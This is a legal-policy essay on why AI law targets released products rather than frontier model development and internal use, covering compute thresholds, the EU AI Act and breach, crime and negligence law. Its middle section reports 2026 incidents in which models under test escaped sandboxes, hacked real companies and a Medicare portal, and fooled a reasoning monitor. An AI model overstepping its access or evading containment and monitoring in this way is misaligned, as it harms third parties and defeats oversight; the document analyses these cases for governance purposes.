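# Why the law covers released AI products but not the development of frontier models, and the proposals to change that

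## How AI law decides when it applies

Most laws on artificial intelligence impose duties on a company when it offers an AI product to someone else. The event that starts a legal duty is called its trigger, and in AI law the trigger is usually a sale, a public release, or a use that affects a customer. Companies train, adjust and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and have their own staff use them, sometimes for months, before any of these events occur. Development is everything a company does to a model before release, deployment is making the model available outside the company, and internal use is using it for real work inside the company. Governments have begun to extend some duties to development and internal use, and whether they should go further is now one of the main disputes in AI policy.

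Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a well-documented example of a model used internally before release. According to its system card, a technical report from April 2026, early signs in training pointed to a model so strong that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting employees use it widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and browsers without human help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Even then, only a small group of partners got access, for defensive security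 work. A law triggered only by general sale would have required nothing at any point in this sequence, even when the company learned what the model could do. Anthropic held the review voluntarily and also chose not to release the model generally, a restriction that, by its account, its own safety policy did not require.

### What a regulator could see at each stage

A frontier model passes through roughly six stages. The stages overlap because companies test models during training and keep training them during internal use.

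| Stage | What the company does | What an outsider could observe unaided | Legal duties that usually begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the model on trillions of words and word fragments | Chip purchases, data centres, electricity demand | Few specific to AI |
| Fine-tuning | Shapes the model's behaviour and skills with further, more selective training | Almost nothing | Few specific to AI |
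| Testing | Measures dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, sometimes with invited outsiders | Nothing until someone publishes results | Few at this moment, though later duties draw on the results |
| Internal use | Gives the model to employees for coding, research and other work | Nothing, short of a leak or an accident | Some risk planning and reporting, in a few jurisdictions |
| Limited release | Opens access to chosen partners | An announcement and the partners' accounts | Depends on how each law defines release |
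| General release | Sells access to the public | The model itself, open to users, researchers and rivals | Most |

Pretraining is the most visible of the early stages because it uses so many chips and so much energy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that governments can track these resources to see which companies are scaling up. Statistical regularities known as scaling laws then let governments estimate roughly how capable the resulting models will be. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving an old one to customers, and by the fine-tuning stage chip and energy use no longer provide even a rough signal.

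From then on, outsiders depend on what the company tells them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what they would need to know: how internal models differ from the public ones, how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring systems. Very little of this is public. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, probably sees more than most. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had chosen to share with METR through other collaborations.

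Testing a model before internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave some staff access to a model built to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this limited use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment testing had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. Pre-deployment testing checks a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous capabilities before outsiders can use it. A rule requiring such tests only before public release would have applied too late for this model, and requiring the same tests before internal use would not have caught the problem.

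The length of the internal period varies a lot. Delaney and colleagues put it at about six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. For GPT-5 they can say only that outside testers had three weeks. GPT-6 Astra is better documented. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes training experiments on Astra-class models in July, then evidence on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, which led the company to confine it to more secure research environments. OpenAI launched Astra publicly on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research division was getting 3.1 workdays of work from AI agents for every workday of human work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of the company's coding product, who called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it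 wasn't generally available" and said it had brought some plans forward by six months.

Such remarks suggest why the gap between internal and public models might grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that release takes effort (filters, interfaces, legal review) that a leading company would rather put into research, and that as progress speeds up, the same few weeks of delay create a larger gap in ability. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. The sample was small, and the interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, namely the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic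 and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, has since drawn on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use. One such model, a research version of Claude, had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

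### Why duties begin at the market

The market-entry trigger comes from older bodies of law that had good reasons for it. Product-safety law governs goods that a business offers to others. A faulty heater in the workshop endangers the people working there, whom workplace law protects, but it endangers the public once it is sold to ten thousand homes. The threat of a liability lawsuit may make a developer careful during training, but a court generally can't order compensation until someone has suffered harm. Sector regulators supervise activities. A banking authority looks at how a lender decides on loans and a medical regulator at what a device does to patients, so neither has much to examine in a general-purpose model that nobody has yet applied to lending or medicine. Caputo notes that laws on frontier models often add to these sector rules.

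Market entry is also a practical trigger. It is a public event with a specific date, so a company can hardly hide it or dispute that it happened. Applying the law only from that point leaves researchers free to try things that may never become products, and companies don't have to give an agency their trade secrets while the work is still in progress.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that frontier AI rules inherited three assumptions: that development and deployment happen at different times, that the risks come from use outside the company, and that duties should therefore attach when a product enters the market. Internal use of a frontier model undermines all three. Employees may work with versions that lack the public product's safety restrictions and can read private code, run programs on company servers or start new training runs. A model that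 helps design its successor is in development and in use at the same time. Internal use may also have no clear start date, because a company can gradually come to rely on an experimental model as it grants the model more permissions.

Regulators also face a circular problem. A regulator must normally establish that a law covers a company before it can demand information from that company. But if the model is unreleased, the regulator needs that information to establish that the law applies, including how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and who is using it. Once a model is on sale, user complaints, press coverage and independent research can supply the evidence. Before then, Kwon and Casper see few sources of evidence other than whistleblowers and accidents.

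Other dangerous industries face oversight earlier. In the United States, drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Kwon and Casper use these examples to show that regulators can see inside a business without exposing its secrets. But a chemist can make and study a new compound without the FDA's permission, and the company has to submit a protocol only when it wants to give the compound to people. The drug comparison therefore supports starting oversight only when outsiders first face a risk, and the disagreement is then about whether a frontier model in a laboratory already puts them at risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully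 its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. All of this happens before any sale, and the risk at that stage became harder to dismiss in 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' computers in several incidents.

Some existing laws do apply to development. Copying books to train a model can infringe copyright even if the model never reaches a customer. European privacy law applies to personal data from the moment a company collects it. Export controls can restrict who gets chips or access to a model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government used them on 12 June 2026 to block non-citizens from two Anthropic models. Computer-crime statutes cover break-ins carried out with a prototype as well as a product, though they are hard to apply when no human intended the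 break-in. These laws protect authors, the people behind the data, national advantage and the owners of computers, and legislators did not write any of them to control the dangers of a powerful model. A developer could comply with all four while building a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, provided it trained the model on licensed text free of personal data, used lawfully bought chips and an isolated network, and gave access only to citizens.

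Newer statutes aimed at frontier models partly close this gap. Laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's AI Act arguably covers some of this too. But Kwon and Casper find that these laws still require the fullest disclosures when developers release a model, namely public transparency reports in the two states and detailed reports on each model in the EU.

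### Measuring models by computing power

A law on frontier models also has to settle which models it covers, which is a separate matter from when its duties start. Legislators have mostly answered with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A simple formula gives a good estimate for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

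Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

A model with 100 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the amount of text that leading models used when Caputo wrote in early 2025. Its estimated training compute would be 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just under 10^25, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold common in US law. It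 would pass the EU threshold about a twelfth of the way through training and the US one about five-sixths of the way through, both before any product existed.

Training compute appeals to anyone who wants to regulate development mainly because developers can estimate it before a run starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, stresses this point and adds that others can verify the figure afterwards. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a definition based on capabilities comes too late to govern the training that produced them. A high compute threshold also keeps the burden off small firms. When the US government first adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked, the most capable models had used about half that or less, so the threshold covered only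 future models whose capabilities were still unknown.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. Training methods improve, so each year a developer can reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, and models below a fixed threshold become more capable. American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the figure, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The unit itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

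Fine-tuning can also change a model without pushing it over a compute threshold. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Adding 1% to the smaller model above would bring it to 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold, even if the extra training had taught it a dangerous skill or removed its safety training. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. One of the researchers interviewed about automated AI research expected companies to keep their largest model unreleased and sell cheaper models distilled from it. If that happens, the models that outsiders can examine may fall below a threshold that the unreleased model exceeds.

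The measure also leaves out computing power used after training. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and none of that adds to its training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, with illustrative figures, that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when the model can use more computing power at run time. The EU threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging approach attach no duty to run-time computing. The omission matters most for internal use, since a developer with its own data centres can give its researchers' agents far more computing power than a paying customer would buy.

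Lawmakers have partial remedies. The EU can designate a model below its compute threshold as a systemic risk. CSIS's comparison contrasts this option with the higher and more rigid American thresholds. The EU can also revise its threshold as technology changes. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen to identify models that deserve closer review. Reviewing an unreleased model requires a legal right to information, which market-entry rules seldom give.

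## Incidents during model testing in 2026 and the law that applied

Outsiders learned about several unreleased models in 2026 because the models had broken into other people's computers during training or testing. Some victims did not notice until the developer wrote to them. A common reply to the gap described above is that ordinary law (computer crime, data protection, negligence, product liability) already covers what a developer does before release, and these cases are a good test of that claim.

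### The break-ins

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. During a test of their maximum hacking ability, several of its models used a zero-day flaw to escape their isolated environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence agency, said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that some employees had known for weeks.

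In response to the Hugging Face news, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

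Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

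The review missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, it also withdrew part of its July account. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it thought that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 mid-attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, and its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

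Other testers reported similar incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access was intentional in this case. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

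The breach of Australia's Medicare system began when OpenAI set an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

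In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

| Incident (2026) | Where the model stood | Who learned of it, and when |
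|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 (January) | Under test before release | Anthropic in August, the public on 9 September |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model (from April) | Under test | Anthropic on 24 July, the victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal (June) | In internal training and evaluation | OpenAI by 12 August, Services Australia on 10 September |
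| OpenAI, Hugging Face (disclosed in July) | Under test, one model an internal prototype | Others before OpenAI, the public on 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 | Under test by a government body | The public on 4 August |
| Meta and Google | Under test | The public in August (Meta) and September (Google) |
| OpenAI research model (September) | In research | OpenAI by 20 September |

A few of these models share a name with a product, but the version that caused the damage was not available to customers. Anthropic's test versions, for instance, ran without the filters it puts on released models to block hacking, because the test was meant to measure what the underlying model could do.

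### Breach notification

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company took another 29 days to notify Services Australia. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff opened the message nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, about three months after the breach occurred.

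No statute clearly required OpenAI to write at all, let alone sooner. Data-breach laws generally place the duty to notify on whoever holds the personal data. Under European privacy law, an organisation in charge of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. Australia's Privacy Act requires an entity that suspects a breach to assess it quickly, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore. Placing the duty on the data holder makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who will not report the breach. In these cases the intruder belonged to a company with the staff to report it, and often only that company knew about it. The first two companies Anthropic reached had detected nothing. If the stolen records included their customers' details, their own deadlines could hardly have started before Anthropic contacted them.

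The duty to report a breach also depends on the type of data. The Medicare agent apparently took no personal information, so the breach would probably not have been notifiable even if Services Australia had caught it in June. If a model takes personal data, its developer may come to hold that data, and privacy law would then apply to what the developer does with it, but this does not amount to a duty to warn the company the data came from. California requires frontier developers to report certain "critical safety incidents", most of them defined by injury or catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act has a reporting duty for serious incidents, but neither was designed for incidents like the hacking of a statistics portal.

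Australia has gone furthest in response. The prime minister's department (PM&C) published the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no reporting rule and set no start date. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, and legislation should reach parliament in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, lists six obligations under consideration, including rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation, and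 security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which would apply well before release.

Another recommendation is that the government explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on existing Australian rules that limit how agencies can use what a hacked company tells them. Without such protections, developers have an incentive to keep quiet, because a prompt report also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them.

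### Computer crime

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes a person who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. A model is not a person in law, so prosecutors have to prove the company's intent, which in practice means its employees' intent. OpenAI's staff wanted their models to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they wanted the models to break into Hugging Face. In the Anthropic cases, staff did tell the models to break into something, but the target was an imaginary company on a network they believed was sealed. Some offences in the Act require only reckless damage, but they still require an intentional break-in, so carelessness in setting up a test is not enough.

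Australian law has the same difficulty. Sparke Helmore says two Criminal Code offences might apply, unauthorised modification of data and unauthorised access to restricted data. Both require the prosecution to prove that a person intended the act. The firm thinks this could be hard when a model acts outside its parameters, and harder still when the evidence is in another country. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Mills (2026) found in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had filed criminal charges in the United States by mid-October either.

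Developers' legal position may change as they learn more about their models. Criminal courts often treat a person as having intended a result if they knew it was practically certain. When Anthropic rebuilt the faulty exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Those rates fall short of practical certainty, but a company that had seen them and still ran Mythos 5 on a network it knew to be open would have a much weaker defence than Anthropic had in the spring.

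Legislators could also stop requiring intent. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill to extend the 1986 Act to the operators of AI agents. In Australia, Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The Australian review suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Such an offence suits the problem well, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the company intended, and it would apply whether or not the model was for sale.

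A civil case in California may produce the first ruling. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the suit as a landmark, and *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out the legal theory. California's computer-crime law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access to it. Another California law, in force since January, prevents a defendant who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

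The January law takes away a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI will say that it knew nothing, since it noticed the intrusion after everyone else. The computer-crime law also gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, so LASST, as an advocacy group, may struggle to show that it can bring the claim. Still, the January law applies to whoever "developed, modified, or used" the AI and doesn't mention sale or release, so in that respect California law treats prototypes and released products the same.

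### Negligence

Negligence is the most promising of the older doctrines for these facts because it doesn't require intent. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage, none of which depends on a product being on the market.

Breach looks fairly easy to argue in the Anthropic cases. The company's July report lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic might answer that there was no settled standard for containing a test and that its rivals had made similar mistakes. American courts have been sceptical of such arguments since 1932, when an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. The court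 reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the way companies, and many of the officials investigating them, talk about "rogue" agents. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the Hugging Face break-in. If they concentrate on how the model behaved, rather than on how managers designed the environment and what they decided, they risk making the company's defence for it. This concern seems right under negligence law, where the question is what people did. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the model's behaviour, because what a developer knew about its model's reckless behaviour helps determine how much care it should have taken.

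One part of causation is simple to show, because Anthropic itself believes that the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network. But Irregular may share the blame, and the harm has to be of a kind the developer could foresee. Before July a company could argue that nobody expected a test to affect the real world, though even then the argument had weaknesses. Anthropic had held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February because it worried about damage to its own systems, and damage to other people's systems is not much harder to foresee. After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, the argument is very hard to make.

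The claim is most likely to fail on duty and damage. Courts readily find a duty not to injure strangers or damage their property, but in the United States and England they are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss when the victim has no contract with the defendant. The victims here mostly lost staff time and had to replace credentials. Opus 4.7 did delete records at the company it attacked, but courts differ on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. In the Medicare case, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the privacy effect minor. The September incident has no known victim, so nobody could sue over it, although OpenAI thought it serious enough to stop training for eleven days.

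Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts are debating whether to handle such cases under the 1986 Act, the Federal Trade Commission's powers or a new statute, and that existing law gives no clear-cut answer. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

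### Product liability

Product liability is stricter than negligence because a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. In most American states it applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, so it does not cover a model that its developer never distributed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is less clear, because it arguably covers a company that builds a model, never sells it, and has its engineers in Paris or Dublin use it in their work. The directive applies from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, but the directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the Union, in the course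 of a commercial activity, when nobody has placed it on the market before.

They probably don't reach much further back than that. A training run in Texas isn't a use in the Union, even if the model breaks into a computer in Berlin. No court has decided whether a safety test inside the Union is a "use" or just part of making the product. The directive also would have done little for the victims of 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face is a company, and so were Anthropic's known victims. The directive also covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December.

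### Whether models are dangerous before release

METR made the case for regulating development before these incidents, in a January 2025 post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that a powerful model, unlike a car or a toy, can harm the public while its developer possesses it, trains it or uses it internally. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims its developer never intended. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, protect their models better and tell outsiders more.

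*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, focuses on how companies use their own models internally. The main risk it describes is that companies will hand AI research over to these models. Each generation would then help build the next faster than staff could check the work, and a flaw in one model could spread to its successors before anyone outside the company knew the models existed. The paper also warns that a company, or a few people within it, could gain enormous power this way without the public noticing.

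The 2026 incidents bear out METR's general claim. Unreleased models harmed strangers, a risk previously supported largely by argument and laboratory experiments. The incidents also give some support to the fear of losing control of models. The Medicare agent is the strongest evidence for this because it was looking up health spending, whereas the models in the hacking tests arguably did roughly what their testers had asked. The Hugging Face case also shows that a model can defeat isolation its developer thought was working. Detection was poor as well. Anthropic took more than six months to find its January case, and its audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

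But this is loss of control in a limited sense. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. None of the models tried to copy itself elsewhere. They acted recklessly to complete a task. A reader can accept every fact in Anthropic's reports and still doubt that AI systems will develop hostile aims of their own.

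The incidents provide no evidence for or against concerns about theft and misuse by insiders. Models gained access to other people's systems, but no thief is known to have broken into the developers' systems, and no employee is known to have directed an attack. The incidents also do not show what happens when models do AI research unsupervised, since none of the models was doing that. However, a company that leaves its research to models will depend on monitors that read the models' reasoning. Anthropic tested whether new monitors of this kind would have caught the incidents and found that they would have missed Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. None of this bears on Apollo's concern about concentrated power.

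A more modest reading is that the incidents show a need for better-isolated test environments and little else. Anthropic's four cases fit this reading, since a properly isolated network would have stopped them all. OpenAI's fit it less well. Its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and in September, two months after the company disclosed this, another of its models reached the internet. Even if better isolation were enough, a legal duty that starts at release would come too late, because most of the break-ins happened during the tests that developers run to decide whether a release is safe.

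## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers earlier stages of development than product law usually does. But this coverage is clear only for models that their developers sell or plan to sell in Europe. Whether the Act also covers a frontier model that a company keeps for its own staff is unsettled, and no court has ruled on the question.

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and much of the argument depends on the difference between them. A general-purpose AI model is the trained network itself. An AI system is something people can use, such as a coding assistant that connects the model to a screen and a company's files and lets it run programs.

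### What the Act covers

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies when any of these things happens:

- A company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define this as first supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- A company puts an AI system into service in the Union. Under Article 3(11), this means supplying it for first use, either to someone else or for the company's own use.
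- An organisation in the Union uses an AI system. The Act calls such an organisation a deployer.
- A company outside the Union provides or uses an AI system, and people in the Union use its output.

The Act covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market, while it also covers systems that are put into service. This difference matters because the Act's rules on catastrophic risk apply to models. Its heaviest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and an agent that does AI research would rarely qualify as high-risk. Those rules are also on hold until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So even if a company's internal research agent fell within the Act as a system, the company would have few duties under it unless the model inside the agent also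 counted as placed on the market.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes product-oriented work in this exclusion, so a company training its next commercial model can rely on it. Other EU law still applies, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory to gather data and verify that a system conforms to the rules. The hacking tests that went wrong in 2026 were supposed to run on simulated networks, so an unintended connection to the internet probably does not make them real-world tests in this sense.

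Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It concerns models that people use to do research, while Article 2(8), which is easily confused with it, concerns research on models that are not yet in use. Both provisions matter to companies that use their models to help build new ones.

### Whether internal use counts

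Pistillo (2026), who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argues in detail in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act covers much internal use. The argument starts from the words "for own use in the Union" in the definition of "putting into service". On this reading, a developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are customers or employees, and nothing in Article 2 expressly excludes internal use.

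This step is hard to fault. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring software and never sells it fits the definition exactly, and it would be strange to exempt that bank from rules its competitors must follow when they buy the same software.

It is harder to show that the Act covers the model as well as the system. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Frontier models are rarely much use on their own. To do research, a model needs access to code, computing power and tools, and giving it these makes it part of a system. On this reading, almost any serious internal use in the Union would count as placing the model on the market, and the Act's duties for models would apply.

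Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that internal use is itself a form of market placement. A Commission guide to EU product rules treats "commercial activity" as supply in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation extends the term to goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of market placement. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive than the one based on Recital 97. Few people would say that a company places a tool on a market by giving it to its own engineers, and this reading would remove most of the difference between market placement and putting into service.

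Excluding internal models would also produce an odd result, because the Act would cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weak model but not one built on the company's most capable model. Kwon and Casper read the provisions much as Pistillo does, and they also consider the scientific exclusion narrow.

#### The objections from the text

The simplest objection is that the legislators included "putting into service" in the rules for systems but not in those for models. Article 3(63) also excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before being placed on the market. A court could apply this wording as written.

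Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's example of internal processes has the same qualification. The exception is a serious difficulty for Pistillo's argument that the Act covers internal models, because that argument depends on the same recital.

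The answer may depend on what "essential" means. An agent that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot is probably essential to providing it. It is less clear whether an agent that spends six months looking for better training methods is essential. The company could say that it already sells its current models without the results. A regulator could reply that the company's business is selling ever more capable models, which requires research. The regulator's argument gets stronger as a company hands more of its research to AI, since at some point the company could no longer produce the next model without that AI.

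Pistillo's argument also depends on the legal weight of recitals. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override it, and Pistillo applies this rule strictly to Recital 109, which might otherwise widen the exclusion for scientific research. A company could apply the same rule to Recital 97, arguing that Article 2(1) covers models only when they reach the market and that a recital can't extend that coverage. Pistillo would presumably answer that Recital 97 explains what market placement means without overriding the article. That answer is reasonable, but the rest of the argument can work only if a court accepts it.

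#### The exclusion for scientific research

A developer could also claim that its internal model is exempt under Article 2(6) because it does scientific research. Pistillo thinks this would rarely succeed. The words "specifically" and "sole" in the article suggest a model made and used for only one purpose, whereas frontier models are general by design. Under Recital 25, the Act still covers other systems that people happen to use for research.

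The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products and processes. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research aimed at products includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Applied to AI, this gives two tests, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves, or training a model to study its internal workings, would be scientific research. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently or to repair weaknesses in current products would be product research.

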